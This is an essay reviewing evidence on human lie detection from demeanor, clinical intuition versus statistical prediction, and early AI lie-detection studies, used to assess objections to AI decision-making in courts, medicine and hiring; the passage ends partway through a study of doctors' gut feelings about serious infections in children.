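# Objections to AI that rest on weak human abilities, and the choice of a human baseline

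## The objection and what it assumes

Courts, hospitals and employers are working out how far to let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions about people, such as whom to believe, how to treat a patient or whom to hire. A common objection is that people can perceive things an AI system cannot. A judge watches a witness's demeanor, meaning how the witness looks and sounds while speaking. A doctor senses that a patient is ill before any test result comes back, and a recruiter forms an impression of a candidate in conversation. Psychologists have tested these abilities for decades and found some of them weak and others useful only under certain conditions. Their findings matter for both the objection and the choice of a human baseline, which is the human performance one compares an AI system with.

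### Judges, doctors and recruiters

In the *2023 Year-end Report on the Federal Judiciary*, U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts (2024) discussed the talk of computers replacing whole professions, including lawyers. He thought that machines could not fully replace the key actors in a court. His example was sentencing, where the judge gauges the sincerity of a defendant's allocution, the statement a defendant may make before hearing the sentence. Much can depend, he wrote, on small signs such as "a shaking hand, a quivering voice" or "a bead of sweat" (quoted in Bloomberg News, *Chief Justice John Roberts says AI will transform how the courts work*, 2023). He added that most people still trust humans more than machines to read such clues correctly, but he did not say how often judges do so.

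Demeanor was only one part of his case. He also contrasted judging with tennis, where a machine can call a serve because the ball either touched the line or did not, while legal questions often fall in gray areas. He was far from hostile to AI, and expected it to help people who cannot afford a lawyer find and fill in court forms. As Howe reported in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*, he also predicted that it would significantly affect judicial work, especially in trial courts.

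Isaac Kohane, who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits the journal NEJM AI, made the medical version of the point in August 2026. In an interview about Digital Health's *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026), he said that AI lacks real common sense and cannot recognize "the subtle cues conveyed by posture, body language, and other nonverbal signals". He also expects AI to transform medicine radically. Three months earlier, in a public debate that Bouvé College of Health Sciences described in *Should AI Be Your Doctor?*, he had argued that AI should be the "always-on, first-line clinical layer" alongside human doctors. He pointed to problems with the care patients get now, including an average wait of 30 days for a new primary care appointment and diagnostic errors that, by his figures, seriously harm about 800,000 Americans a year. Both debaters warned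 that their assigned sides might not fully match their own views, so the speech is limited evidence of what he believes. But someone can consistently think that AI misses body language and that patients would be better off with AI.

*The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026), an essay for TIME, describes the ability most fully. Natasha Chida, who directs the internal medicine residency at Johns Hopkins Hospital, recalls that early in medical school she saw a patient with abdominal pain and constipation and decided it was irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician asked the patient the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the ground and gently told her that she seemed worried. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer. The physician told Chida afterwards, "When you care, you get a feel for it."

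Irritable bowel syndrome remained the most likely diagnosis after the physician noticed the patient's fear, but the physician spent the next fifteen minutes on that fear and her future cancer screening. The physician had known her for a long time and checked the impression by asking. Chida, who had only begun to train as a doctor, had missed the fear. A single success cannot show how often doctors overlook fear or see it where there is none. The essay's claim is about good doctors with enough time. Chida grants that AI can do "incredible things", that many physicians no longer have time to observe their patients, and that AI could probably replace the ones who only ask questions and hand over a plan.

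Recruiters tend to put it more bluntly. College Recruiter's *The Personality Gap* (2026) urges employers to turn on the camera and look for "the intangibles that an algorithm will never be able to see". College Recruiter is a job site writing on its own blog for the employers it serves, so this is better evidence that people hold the belief than that it is true. London Business School's *Why we still need human insight* makes the milder claim that AI cannot understand team dynamics or an organisation's culture, and should support the people who hire without replacing them.

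### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the reasoning in steps, but it has roughly this shape:

1. The task needs a certain ability, such as telling from demeanor whether a defendant is sincere.
2. People have that ability to a useful degree.
3. AI systems lack the ability, or have less of it.
4. Nothing that AI systems do better makes up for the lack.

Therefore people should make the decision.

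Someone could reject any of the argument's four assumptions, including the assumption that the ability is needed. Richard Niall, Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, observed in a lecture on civil and criminal fact-finding generally that courts now rarely hear a witness's oral account without testing it against some documentary record (Niall, 2025, *AI and the Judicial System*). Where emails and purchase orders settle what happened, a court has less need to read anyone's face. Roberts's example of remorse is well chosen in this respect, because business records like these don't usually show whether someone is remorseful.

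What AI lacks changes over time, and even people who share the objection disagree about it. Kohane says that AI cannot recognize nonverbal cues. Chida counts human expressions among the information that AI processes well, but says that AI "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist". In a close reading of the Chief Justice's report, Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer, expected that people would eventually claim that AI-powered successors to the lie detector were more reliable than human observers (Butterick, in *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*), though such claims could turn out to be wrong.

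Premise 4, that nothing makes up for the lack, gets the least attention and probably deserves the most. An AI system could be unable to notice posture and still make fewer mistakes overall. Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which doctors working alone reached 74% accuracy in diagnosis. Doctors who could consult a large language model (a text-generating program of the kind behind ChatGPT) reached 76%, and the model by itself scored 16 percentage points above the unaided doctors. Only a tenth of the doctors had much experience with such models, and the model is now several generations old. A more interesting limitation is that both the doctors and the model worked from written case descriptions, so somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. Chida could fairly answer that the noticing was over before the test began. The experiment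 is good evidence that the model reasoned well from a record, but it didn't test who would have made the better record.

Research on human performance bears mainly on premise 2, that people have the ability to a useful degree. Judges disagree about this premise. In *Conversations of a Lifetime*, an article on exchanges between judge and defendant at sentencing, a judge reports being impressed by defendants' sincerity more often than not. Lord Leggatt, a senior English judge, compared judging a witness's truthfulness by demeanor to "spinning a coin" (reported by Legal Futures in *Leggatt*). The results of lie-detection experiments are much closer to Leggatt's view. Legal practice has hardly changed in response. Griffin (2024), in the *Texas Law Review*, finds that confidence in demeanor evidence endures despite the research, and that the American law on confronting witnesses still treats questioning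 in person as enough to make testimony reliable.

If premise 2 is false for some ability, the argument fails, and a supporter of human judges or doctors needs a different argument. This does not show that AI should decide. If a trembling hand has little to do with lying, a camera and a neural network may learn no more from it than a judge does, and the sensible remedy might be to keep the judge and tell them to ignore the hand. There may also be good reasons to have a human decide that do not depend on reading hands.

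Premise 2 can also be true when the human ability is weak, but premise 4 is then harder to defend. Suppose that reading a patient's posture adds two percentage points to a doctor's diagnostic accuracy, and that an AI system without this ability is ten points better at everything else. The doctor has an ability the machine lacks, but the machine still makes fewer errors. A defender of the objection therefore has to show that the ability exists and also weigh its size against the AI system's advantages.

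### Accuracy and standing

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one: that people are accurate, that they are more accurate than AI, and that they have the right or authority to decide, whatever their error rate.

Either of the two claims about accuracy can be true without the other. The doctors in the 2023 experiment were right about three times in four, which is respectable, but the model was right more often. Conversely, people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question do better than a machine that is right 50% of the time, though nobody should rely on either. In medicine, the comparison is now openly disputed. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians work with AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji calls this a bold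 prediction and urges caution, drawing on medicine's long experience of trying to measure and improve the quality of care.

Standing is a separate question, which more accurate machines would not settle. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can sound like a judge and summarize evidence like one, and then asks, "Should we let AI judge us?" Niall distinguishes standing from accuracy most clearly. He treats invented citations and other inaccuracies as practical problems that better technology and habits will probably fix. For him, the fundamental issues are what a court may properly delegate and whether judging would remain transparent and independent if it did. A court's orders can send someone to prison or evict a family, and in Niall's account people comply with them because they respect the process that produced them. Eugene Tunik, who argued against Kohane in the May debate,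 made the related point that clinicians are doctors because they deliver the care and bear the responsibility, and AI does neither.

Some statements that sound like claims about accuracy are about legitimacy. Kralik (2026), in *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, holds that judges must personally evaluate credibility because this preserves independent human judgment in the justice system. An experiment showing that judges evaluate credibility badly would not refute this view, though it might raise doubts about what the system gains. Roberts, quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *AI latest technological frontier impacting judiciary*, wrote that studies show a "human-AI fairness gap", in which the public regards human rulings, for all their flaws, as fairer than a machine's. This is evidence about public acceptance. On Niall's view, acceptance matters in itself, but it is not evidence that human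 rulings contain fewer mistakes.

Some decisions have no agreed answer against which to count mistakes. Kohane's Human Values Project asked doctors around the world whether they should place a feeding tube, against her will, in a woman with severe anorexia who was refusing food. In *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (Boles, 2026), Kohane says the doctors split evenly, as did the AI models. American doctors cared more about the patient's autonomy than their colleagues in East Asia, South America or Central Europe. The models gave it less weight than the Americans did, and each had its own consistent leaning. A hospital usually picks one model, and so adopts that model's leaning. Weinstein (2026), in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, makes a related objection, that AI does not know a patient's goals, fears or tolerance for risk. A doctor doesn't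 know them either without asking, but they belong to the patient, and measuring diagnostic skill can't show how much they should count.

### How researchers measure these abilities

The two claims about accuracy do need numbers. The simplest measure is the percentage of judgments that are right, compared with the percentage expected from guessing. If half of 100 statements are lies, guessing by coin flip gets 50 right on average, so a judge who gets 60 right is ten percentage points above chance.

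That figure means little without the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is, such as the share of statements that are lies. If only 10 statements in 100 are lies, someone who believes every statement will be right 90 times and catch no liars. The base rate also affects how likely an accusation is to be correct. A judge might spot 60% of lies and believe 60% of true statements. When 50 of 100 statements are lies, the judge calls 50 people liars and is right about 30 of them. When only 10 are lies, the same judge calls 42 people liars and is right about 6.

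Hiring researchers mostly use validity, the correlation between a judgment, such as an interview score, and the later outcome it is meant to predict. A validity of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. If both scores follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 candidates in the top half on the interview end up in the top half on job performance, compared with 50 by chance. With a validity of 0.5, about 67 do.

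Medical studies often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a warning score has an AUC of 0.8, and one repeatedly picks a patient who later deteriorated and a patient who did not, the one who deteriorated has the higher score in about 80 of 100 pairs. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing a doctor with a program, or one hospital with another. For the same reason, a score with an AUC of 0.8 can produce mostly false alarms on a ward where one patient in fifty deteriorates.

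## Judging truthfulness from demeanor

For centuries, common-law courts have let judges and juries assess witnesses' credibility from their demeanor. American jurors normally see each witness in person and decide whom to believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes a model instruction from one federal circuit that tells jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", and a legal scholar's view that "lie detecting is what our juries do best".

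The same belief affects appeals. Appeal judges mostly work from a written record, and they usually defer to the trial judge on which witnesses to believe. The Supreme Court of Canada explained why in *R v Belnavis*, in a passage reproduced in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Demeanour Evidence*, an article on the Canadian legal blog Slaw. The court said that trial judges observe witnesses and hear their tone, and so learn a great deal that "is not necessarily evident from a written transcript". If so, people who see and hear a speaker should detect lies better than people who only read the words, and psychologists can test this.

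Canadian judges have also doubted that demeanor is a good guide to truthfulness. In one case that Slaw describes, a disciplinary panel had found a lawyer's accuser "forthright" without saying why. The Ontario Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing and called demeanor alone "a notoriously unreliable predictor" of whether evidence is accurate. In *R v Rhayel*, the same court warned that people often mistake sincerity for truthfulness, and allowed an appeal partly because the trial judge had put too much weight on demeanor in a videotaped statement. The Supreme Court was less skeptical of demeanor in *R v N.S.*, where a complainant in a sexual assault case wanted to testify in a niqab, a veil that covers most of the face. The court acknowledged that it had no expert evidence on whether seeing a face helps anyone assess credibility, but it still found a strong connection between seeing the face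 and a fair trial. It held the practice "too deeply rooted in our criminal justice system to be set aside" without compelling evidence. That puts the burden of proof on skeptics of demeanor, who have a lot of evidence.

### What people achieve in experiments

Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether statements by 4,435 speakers were lies. Researchers in this field ask volunteers to lie or tell the truth, usually on camera, and ask other people which they did. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, half of them lies, that each lasted just under a minute. The judges did not know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot.

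People judging truthfulness from demeanor were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. The two figures differ because people lean toward belief, and called about 56% of all statements true. They were still slightly more likely to call a statement a lie when it was one (47%) than when it was true (39%), so the 47% figure doesn't mean that they were worse than chance at detecting lies.

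Results varied little from study to study. The best of 292 groups got 73% right and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgments, while studies with many clustered near the average. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the occasional report of 70% accuracy is most plausibly due to luck.

Professional experience made little difference. The data included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the other people did better by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and everyone else 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences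 between the studies. Professionals were a little more suspicious, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for other people.

The results most important to the reasoning in *Belnavis* concern what people could see and hear of the speaker. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With sound alone they reached 53%, and with both 54%. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who both saw and heard the speaker. Fewer experiments used transcripts than recordings, so a small advantage for live observers could have gone undetected, but these results don't suggest the large advantage that appeal courts attribute to trial judges.

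The value of such a judgment in court depends on the base rate of lying, which nobody knows. If 20% of witnesses lie, then 200 of every 1,000 are lying and 800 are truthful. A judge with average ability correctly accuses 94 of the liars (47%) and wrongly accuses 312 of the truthful witnesses (39%). About 23% of these 406 accusations are correct, while 20% of all witnesses are lying. The judge's trust is no more informative. Of the witnesses the judge believes, 82% are truthful, compared with 80% of all witnesses.

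When an average judge accuses a witness of lying, the odds that the witness is lying rise by a factor of 47/39, or about 1.2, whatever the base rate of lying. If half of all witnesses lied, an accusation would be right about 55% of the time. Courts treat demeanor as a reason to defer to whoever heard the witness, but they would probably not do the same for other evidence this weak.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

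These results have two main explanations. People may be looking for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, in which case they could learn to look for better ones. Or liars and truthful people may behave so similarly that training observers would not help much.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. The model describes how someone judges a fact that they cannot observe directly. Here the fact is whether a speaker is lying, and the observer infers it from cues such as pauses, eye contact or the amount of detail in a story. Each cue has one correlation with the fact and another with the observer's judgment. The amount of detail, for example, has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with seeming to lie. Liars give somewhat fewer details, but observers treat missing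 detail as a stronger sign of lying than it is.

With several cues at once, researchers fit two formulas. One uses the cues to predict who is lying, and the other uses the same cues to predict whom observers will think is lying. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, the observers' accuracy, measured as a correlation, is a product of three numbers:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict observers' judgments) × (how closely the two sets of predictions agree)

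If people relied on the wrong cues, the last number would be low. If the cues themselves were weak, the first would be. From the published studies, Hartwig and Bond estimated:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The agreement between the two sets of predictions is close to its maximum of 1, so observers mostly use the right cues. Their accuracy is low mainly because the cues to lying are weak: the figure is 0.36, compared with an average of 0.80 in 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment. Raising the agreement to 1 would lift accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If lying produced cues as informative as those in the other studies, the same observers would reach about 0.47.

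The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it rather than measuring it directly. They divided the overall accuracy by the other two numbers, which came from partly different sets of experiments. If the errors of the two formulas are correlated to the degree usual in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Observers would then have somewhat more room to improve, but weak cues would still be the main limit.

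A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Across 57 cues, the more strongly a cue was associated with lying, the more it tended to make people seem to be lying, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation rose to 0.72 in studies that measured both associations on the same speakers. People did overreact to the cues, as the average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with their judgments and only 0.09 with actual lying. But Hartwig and Bond found no cue that observers reliably interpreted in the wrong direction.

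People are bad at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51 of them when researchers asked how to spot a liar. Yet eye contact has no correlation with lying across 32 studies, and observers don't rely on it much either. They were far more likely to think speakers were lying if the speakers seemed incompetent or ambivalent. That observers rely so little on eye contact in practice helps to explain why training in the "correct" signs has achieved so little. In one experiment, people improved slightly after training in real cues and also after training in made-up ones.

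Even the 0.36 may be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations suggesting that, if journals had favored positive results even slightly, the published record would be consistent with people having no usable cues at all. Many of the cues behind the figure, such as plausibility, logical structure and amount of detail, are also features of the story rather than of demeanor, and a transcript preserves them. The voice may give some information, since speakers who sounded direct were less often lying (a correlation of −0.30, from seven studies), but the face and body give very little.

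### Stakes, time and evidence

A trial judge could fairly object that students lying to a camera have nothing to lose, and that high stakes might make a liar's fear or guilt show. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted observers to believe them, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to spot, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the literature as a whole, however, observers were 53.9% accurate with motivated speakers and 53.4% with unmotivated ones, which is no real difference. Some studies have examined murderers' lies and lies in criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies stays within a few points of 50%.

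Stakes also affect honest people. In silent video, viewers believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones, and Bond and DePaulo argue that fear of disbelief makes people look deceptive whether or not they are lying. An innocent defendant facing prison would feel that fear strongly. The objection can't be fully answered, because no ethical experiment can threaten volunteers with prison, and after a real trial nobody can be certain who lied. But anyone who relies on it needs evidence that high stakes make liars look different from frightened truthful people, and experiments so far provide little.

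Trial judges also watch a witness for hours and can notice a change in manner. In *N.S.*, the Supreme Court of Canada cited a New Zealand judge's description of a calm witness who starts to gabble, or stares at their feet, when a question comes too close. The nearest laboratory test compares observers who have already seen the speaker with observers who have not. Familiarity raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%, which is a real gain but still a poor basis for a finding of fact. A sudden change of manner might be a good reason to ask another question, since the witness could be lying, but could also be embarrassed or angry at the lawyer.

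Defenders of demeanor can also cite Bond and DePaulo's statistics. They calculate that truths and lies differ by about 0.40 standard deviations (d) in how truthful they seem. This is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study, and they say the ability is not trivial. But their standard deviation mainly reflects how much the judges differ from one another. Judges differ little, so even a small gap between truths and lies produces a relatively large d. Another measure, d′, compares the gap with the overlap between true and false statements, and it averages only 0.24. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is an AUC of about 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. So the ability probably exists, but premise 2 of the objection, that people have it to a useful degree, still fails for most purposes.

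Checking what people say works better than watching how they say it. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they usually mention physical evidence or other people and rarely the liar's behavior at the time, and the discovery often took days or months. Police interviewers can speed this up with a technique called the strategic use of evidence. In an early experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all the volunteers touched a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When interviewers revealed at the start that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, both thieves and innocent people gave plausible reasons for touching it, and observers could not tell them apart. When interviewers held the fingerprints back and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted evidence they did not know about.

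Brennen and Magnussen think the best general advice available is for the interviewer to let the person give a free account, and then introduce independent information late and gradually. They are much less impressed by methods that score a statement without outside evidence. Criteria-Based Content Analysis, probably the most widely used of these, counts features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Studies have put its accuracy at around 70%, but one reanalysis suggests about 58% is more realistic. If its users set the threshold to catch 95% of lies, they would also flag about 75% of true statements.

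Strategic questioning tests truthfulness without relying on demeanor, so the thief's denial would be just as damning in a transcript as in person. It does support the court practice of live questioning by someone who knows the file and can decide what to ask next. But some cases offer nothing to check answers against, as when a judge has two conflicting accounts of a private conversation and no documents. Judges are most tempted to rely on demeanor in these cases, where it is no more accurate than in others. A judge who cannot find other evidence may have to decide on the burden of proof, which is unsatisfying but does not depend on reading faces.

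These experiments concern lies about facts. They do not directly test Chief Justice Roberts's example of judging a defendant's sincerity at sentencing, which is a slightly different task. Still, a judge who is confident of reading remorse would need some reason to think that remorse is easier to detect than lying.

### AI lie detection

If cues are weak, an AI system that watches the same witness should also do poorly. The most relevant test is *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025). In 12 experiments, the researchers gave video or audio recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and prompted it to answer as various kinds of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends, where it classified most speakers as truthful. With recordings of students who denied cheating on a game, it classified more than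 three-quarters of them as liars. In one experiment, it classified 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths, according to Michigan State University's news release on the study, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

Such a model catches most liars because it labels nearly everyone a liar. Its accuracy was 85.8% for liars and 19.5% for honest people, which averages to about 53%, close to the human figure. The model got only 15.9% right when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic mix of honest people and liars for interviews that human observers judge with over 70% accuracy.

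Other models have erred in the opposite direction. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that earlier chatbots called 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the model and the instructions, while people called 59% to 64% true. An AI's tendency to answer "liar" therefore varies with the model, the setting and the wording of the request.

A follow-up shows how easily such a leaning can shift. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 written statements to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They prompted the models with each of seven psychological theories of lying, and in half of the runs they also supplied passages from the theory's main publications. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to it. The theories did little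 to help the models tell lies from truth, but they strongly affected how often the models called a statement true, from 32% of the time with one theory to 88% with another.

The models in both studies are weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and newer models could do better. How much better depends on whether the statements contain enough information to distinguish lies from truth. A more capable model could certainly read a long file faster and notice that the testimony conflicts with an email. This kind of checking already works for people and does not require video of the witness.

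Computer programs trained specifically to classify statements beat people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of work on programs that look for lies in written or transcribed words. It combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes one direct comparison on interview transcripts. Ordinary people reached 54.7% accuracy and experts 59.4%, while programs reached 69.4% or 77.3%, depending on which features of the text they used.

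There are good reasons to expect accuracy below 74% in practice. Only about one in eight of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth someone could fully verify. In some reports, the "lies" were statements that human raters had thought were lies, so a program could score well by copying human mistakes. Fake online reviews were the most common material. One popular collection took its genuine reviews from a travel website and its fake ones from paid writers on another site, so a program could learn to tell the two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying. Testing on a separate dataset lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points on average, and some programs did no better than chance on a different kind of lie. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, perhaps because researchers mostly used them without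 extra training. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover later studies.

The base rate also matters here. The table applies the earlier example of 200 liars among 1,000 witnesses to the average person, Gemini 1.5 Flash in the lopsided experiment, and the average text classifier. It assumes the classifier is equally accurate on lies and truths.

| Who or what judges | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Witnesses accused | Accusations that are correct |
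|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 406 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment (Higley) | 86% | 81% | 816 | 21% |
| Text classifiers, average (Loconte and colleagues) | 74% | 26% | 354 | 42% |

The classifier is clearly the best of the three, but most of the people it flags as lying are still telling the truth. Its success is not evidence that demeanor reveals lying, because it had no video or audio of them.

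Some researchers hope that cameras will detect signals that people cannot see. Slaw's article describes a system, developed by the psychologist Kang Lee, that measures changes in blood flow under the skin of the face. Lee has said in a talk that it detects lies with about 85% accuracy. The article's author notes that skin color and culture might affect the results, but concludes that the technology is already better than people. The inventor's figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Brennen and Magnussen cite a review of physiological and neuroscientific lie detectors that found none with reliable and valid results.

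Weak human lie detection is not evidence that AI lie detectors work. People score 54%, so a new system could beat them without being very accurate, but that doesn't show that any system does. Someone selling a detector that uses a new cue should have to show that it works on new people, on statements whose truth is known for certain, and at a realistic rate of lying.

Even if a good lie detector existed, people might not accept its accusations. Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to judge written statements, half of them lies, with help from a supposed AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its accuracy at either 54% or 89%. Participants saw its verdict on a scale from "certain lie" to "certain truth", then gave their own on the same scale. When the 89% version labeled a statement a lie, participants rated the statement about 17 points (out of 100) closer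 to "certain truth" than the detector had. When it labeled a statement true, they rated the statement only about 3 points closer to "certain lie".

Participants changed the detector's verdicts most when it was most confident that a statement was a lie. Part of this could be an artifact, since a verdict at the end of a scale leaves more room to move toward the middle. But that would apply equally to confident verdicts of "true", and the changes to those did not grow significantly with confidence. People's adjustments lowered the 89% detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.76. With the 54% detector, they made no significant difference. On average, even the participants who had the better detector rated themselves slightly better than it at spotting lies.

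Their reluctance would make more sense outside the experiment. If 200 of 1,000 witnesses were lying, a detector that correctly classified 89% of both lies and truths would accuse 266 people, 88 of them innocent. Other people may trust a detector too readily. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues summarize, participants without an algorithm's support were reluctant to accuse anyone. Those who chose to see the algorithm's predictions were more likely to go along with an accusation than those who were shown the predictions without asking.

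## Clinical intuition in medicine and psychology

Doctors and nurses use the word "intuition" for three abilities. They gather cues at the bedside, as when Chida's supervising physician saw that a patient was looking at the ground. They combine what they know about a patient into a prediction, such as whether the patient will relapse. And they sometimes sense with alarm that something is wrong, even though they can't say what. Someone can notice a lot and still weigh it badly, so we may learn little about one ability from evidence about another.

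### Combining cues into a prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl separated collecting information from combining it. Clinical judgment, in his sense, means thinking a case over, perhaps after talking to colleagues, while statistical prediction means applying a fixed rule or formula to the facts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* explains that both methods can use interviewers' ratings, life history and test results, so a formula can take a human impression as one of its inputs. Meehl asked which method predicts better once the facts are collected.

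Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did well. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that later studies had overwhelmingly agreed with the early ones. By then there were 136 studies, and he estimated that no more than 5% favored clinicians.

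The full meta-analysis, which statistically pools the studies' results, is slightly more favorable to clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical judgment was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies neither method was much better, but a formula is usually much cheaper to use than an expert.

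The advantage held across tasks, kinds of judge and levels of experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This counts against the objection to AI, because people are supposed to pick up in conversation what a form leaves out. The interviews may still have yielded useful facts that the clinicians then weighed badly.

A 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research on mental health practitioners, with 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners' judgment. In the most stringent sample, of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the kind of formula and the amount of information available, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic.

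### Why a formula can beat the experts behind it

The online notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describe how such a formula might come about. Researchers ask heart specialists which features of an electrocardiogram they look at, then fit a statistical model that uses those features to predict which patients turn out to have a serious heart condition. The model often predicts better than the specialists, even though they supplied all the cues.

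Part of the reason is that the model's weights come from recorded outcomes, while a specialist relies on memory and training. The larger part is probably that the model gives the same answer for the same patient every time, whereas a doctor may take a symptom seriously on Monday and play it down on Friday after a week of false alarms.

The lens model from research on lie detection shows how much consistency can matter. Hartwig and Bond put observers' accuracy at 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93, or 0.21, where the 0.63 measures how well a formula can predict the observers' judgments from the cues. If this formula replaced the observers, it would use their cues and weights, including their mistakes, but apply them identically each time. The 0.63 would become 1, and accuracy would rise to 0.36 × 0.93, or about 0.33. Correcting the weights as well would raise it only to 0.36, so most of the improvement comes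 from removing the observers' inconsistency.

This arithmetic treats whatever the formula can't reproduce in a person's judgment as noise, which is sometimes wrong. A doctor may be responding to a real sign that nobody wrote down, or to a rare fact that the formula leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Experts may also misdescribe their cues, as people do when researchers ask how they spot liars, and a formula built from their descriptions would then leave out some of the cues they actually use.

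### Closer results in medicine

The gap is smaller when doctors predict the course of an illness. A systematic review of 41 studies compared clinical judgment with prognostic models, which are formulas that estimate a patient's risk of a later outcome. The median AUC was 0.71 for clinical judgment and 0.73 for the models.

That is close to a tie, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the two-point difference is too small to support either side. Still, formulas clearly have not beaten doctors by a wide margin at this task. One possible explanation is that a doctor who has met the patient has information the model lacks, whereas the classic comparisons concentrated on how people and formulas combine information. If so, doctors may be gathering information well enough to make up for combining it less well. The AUC also measures only ranking, so a doctor could score well and still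 tell every patient that their risk is twice what it is.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between diagnostic rules and doctors mostly to where each sets the threshold for calling a patient ill. Suppose a rule sends 50 of 100 patients for a scan and a doctor sends 30. The rule will probably miss fewer cases and cause more unnecessary scans, even if both are equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones. The better choice depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a needless scan.

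The case against clinical judgment is solid but narrower than commonly believed. On average, people combine cues modestly less reliably than a formula does, and in medicine the difference may be close to zero.

### The sense that something is wrong

A feeling of alarm can prompt a doctor to look again, though it can't replace a diagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the doctor felt alarmed about, and specificity is the share of the other patients the doctor did not feel alarmed about.

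In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner or community pediatrician in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether they judged the illness to be serious from the history and examination (the clinical impression), and whether they had an intuition that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why (the gut feeling).

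Only 21 of the children later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, usually pneumonia. The doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of them, a sensitivity of 61.9%. Specificity was 97.2%, but so few children were seriously ill that about eight in nine gut feelings were false alarms (107 in total).

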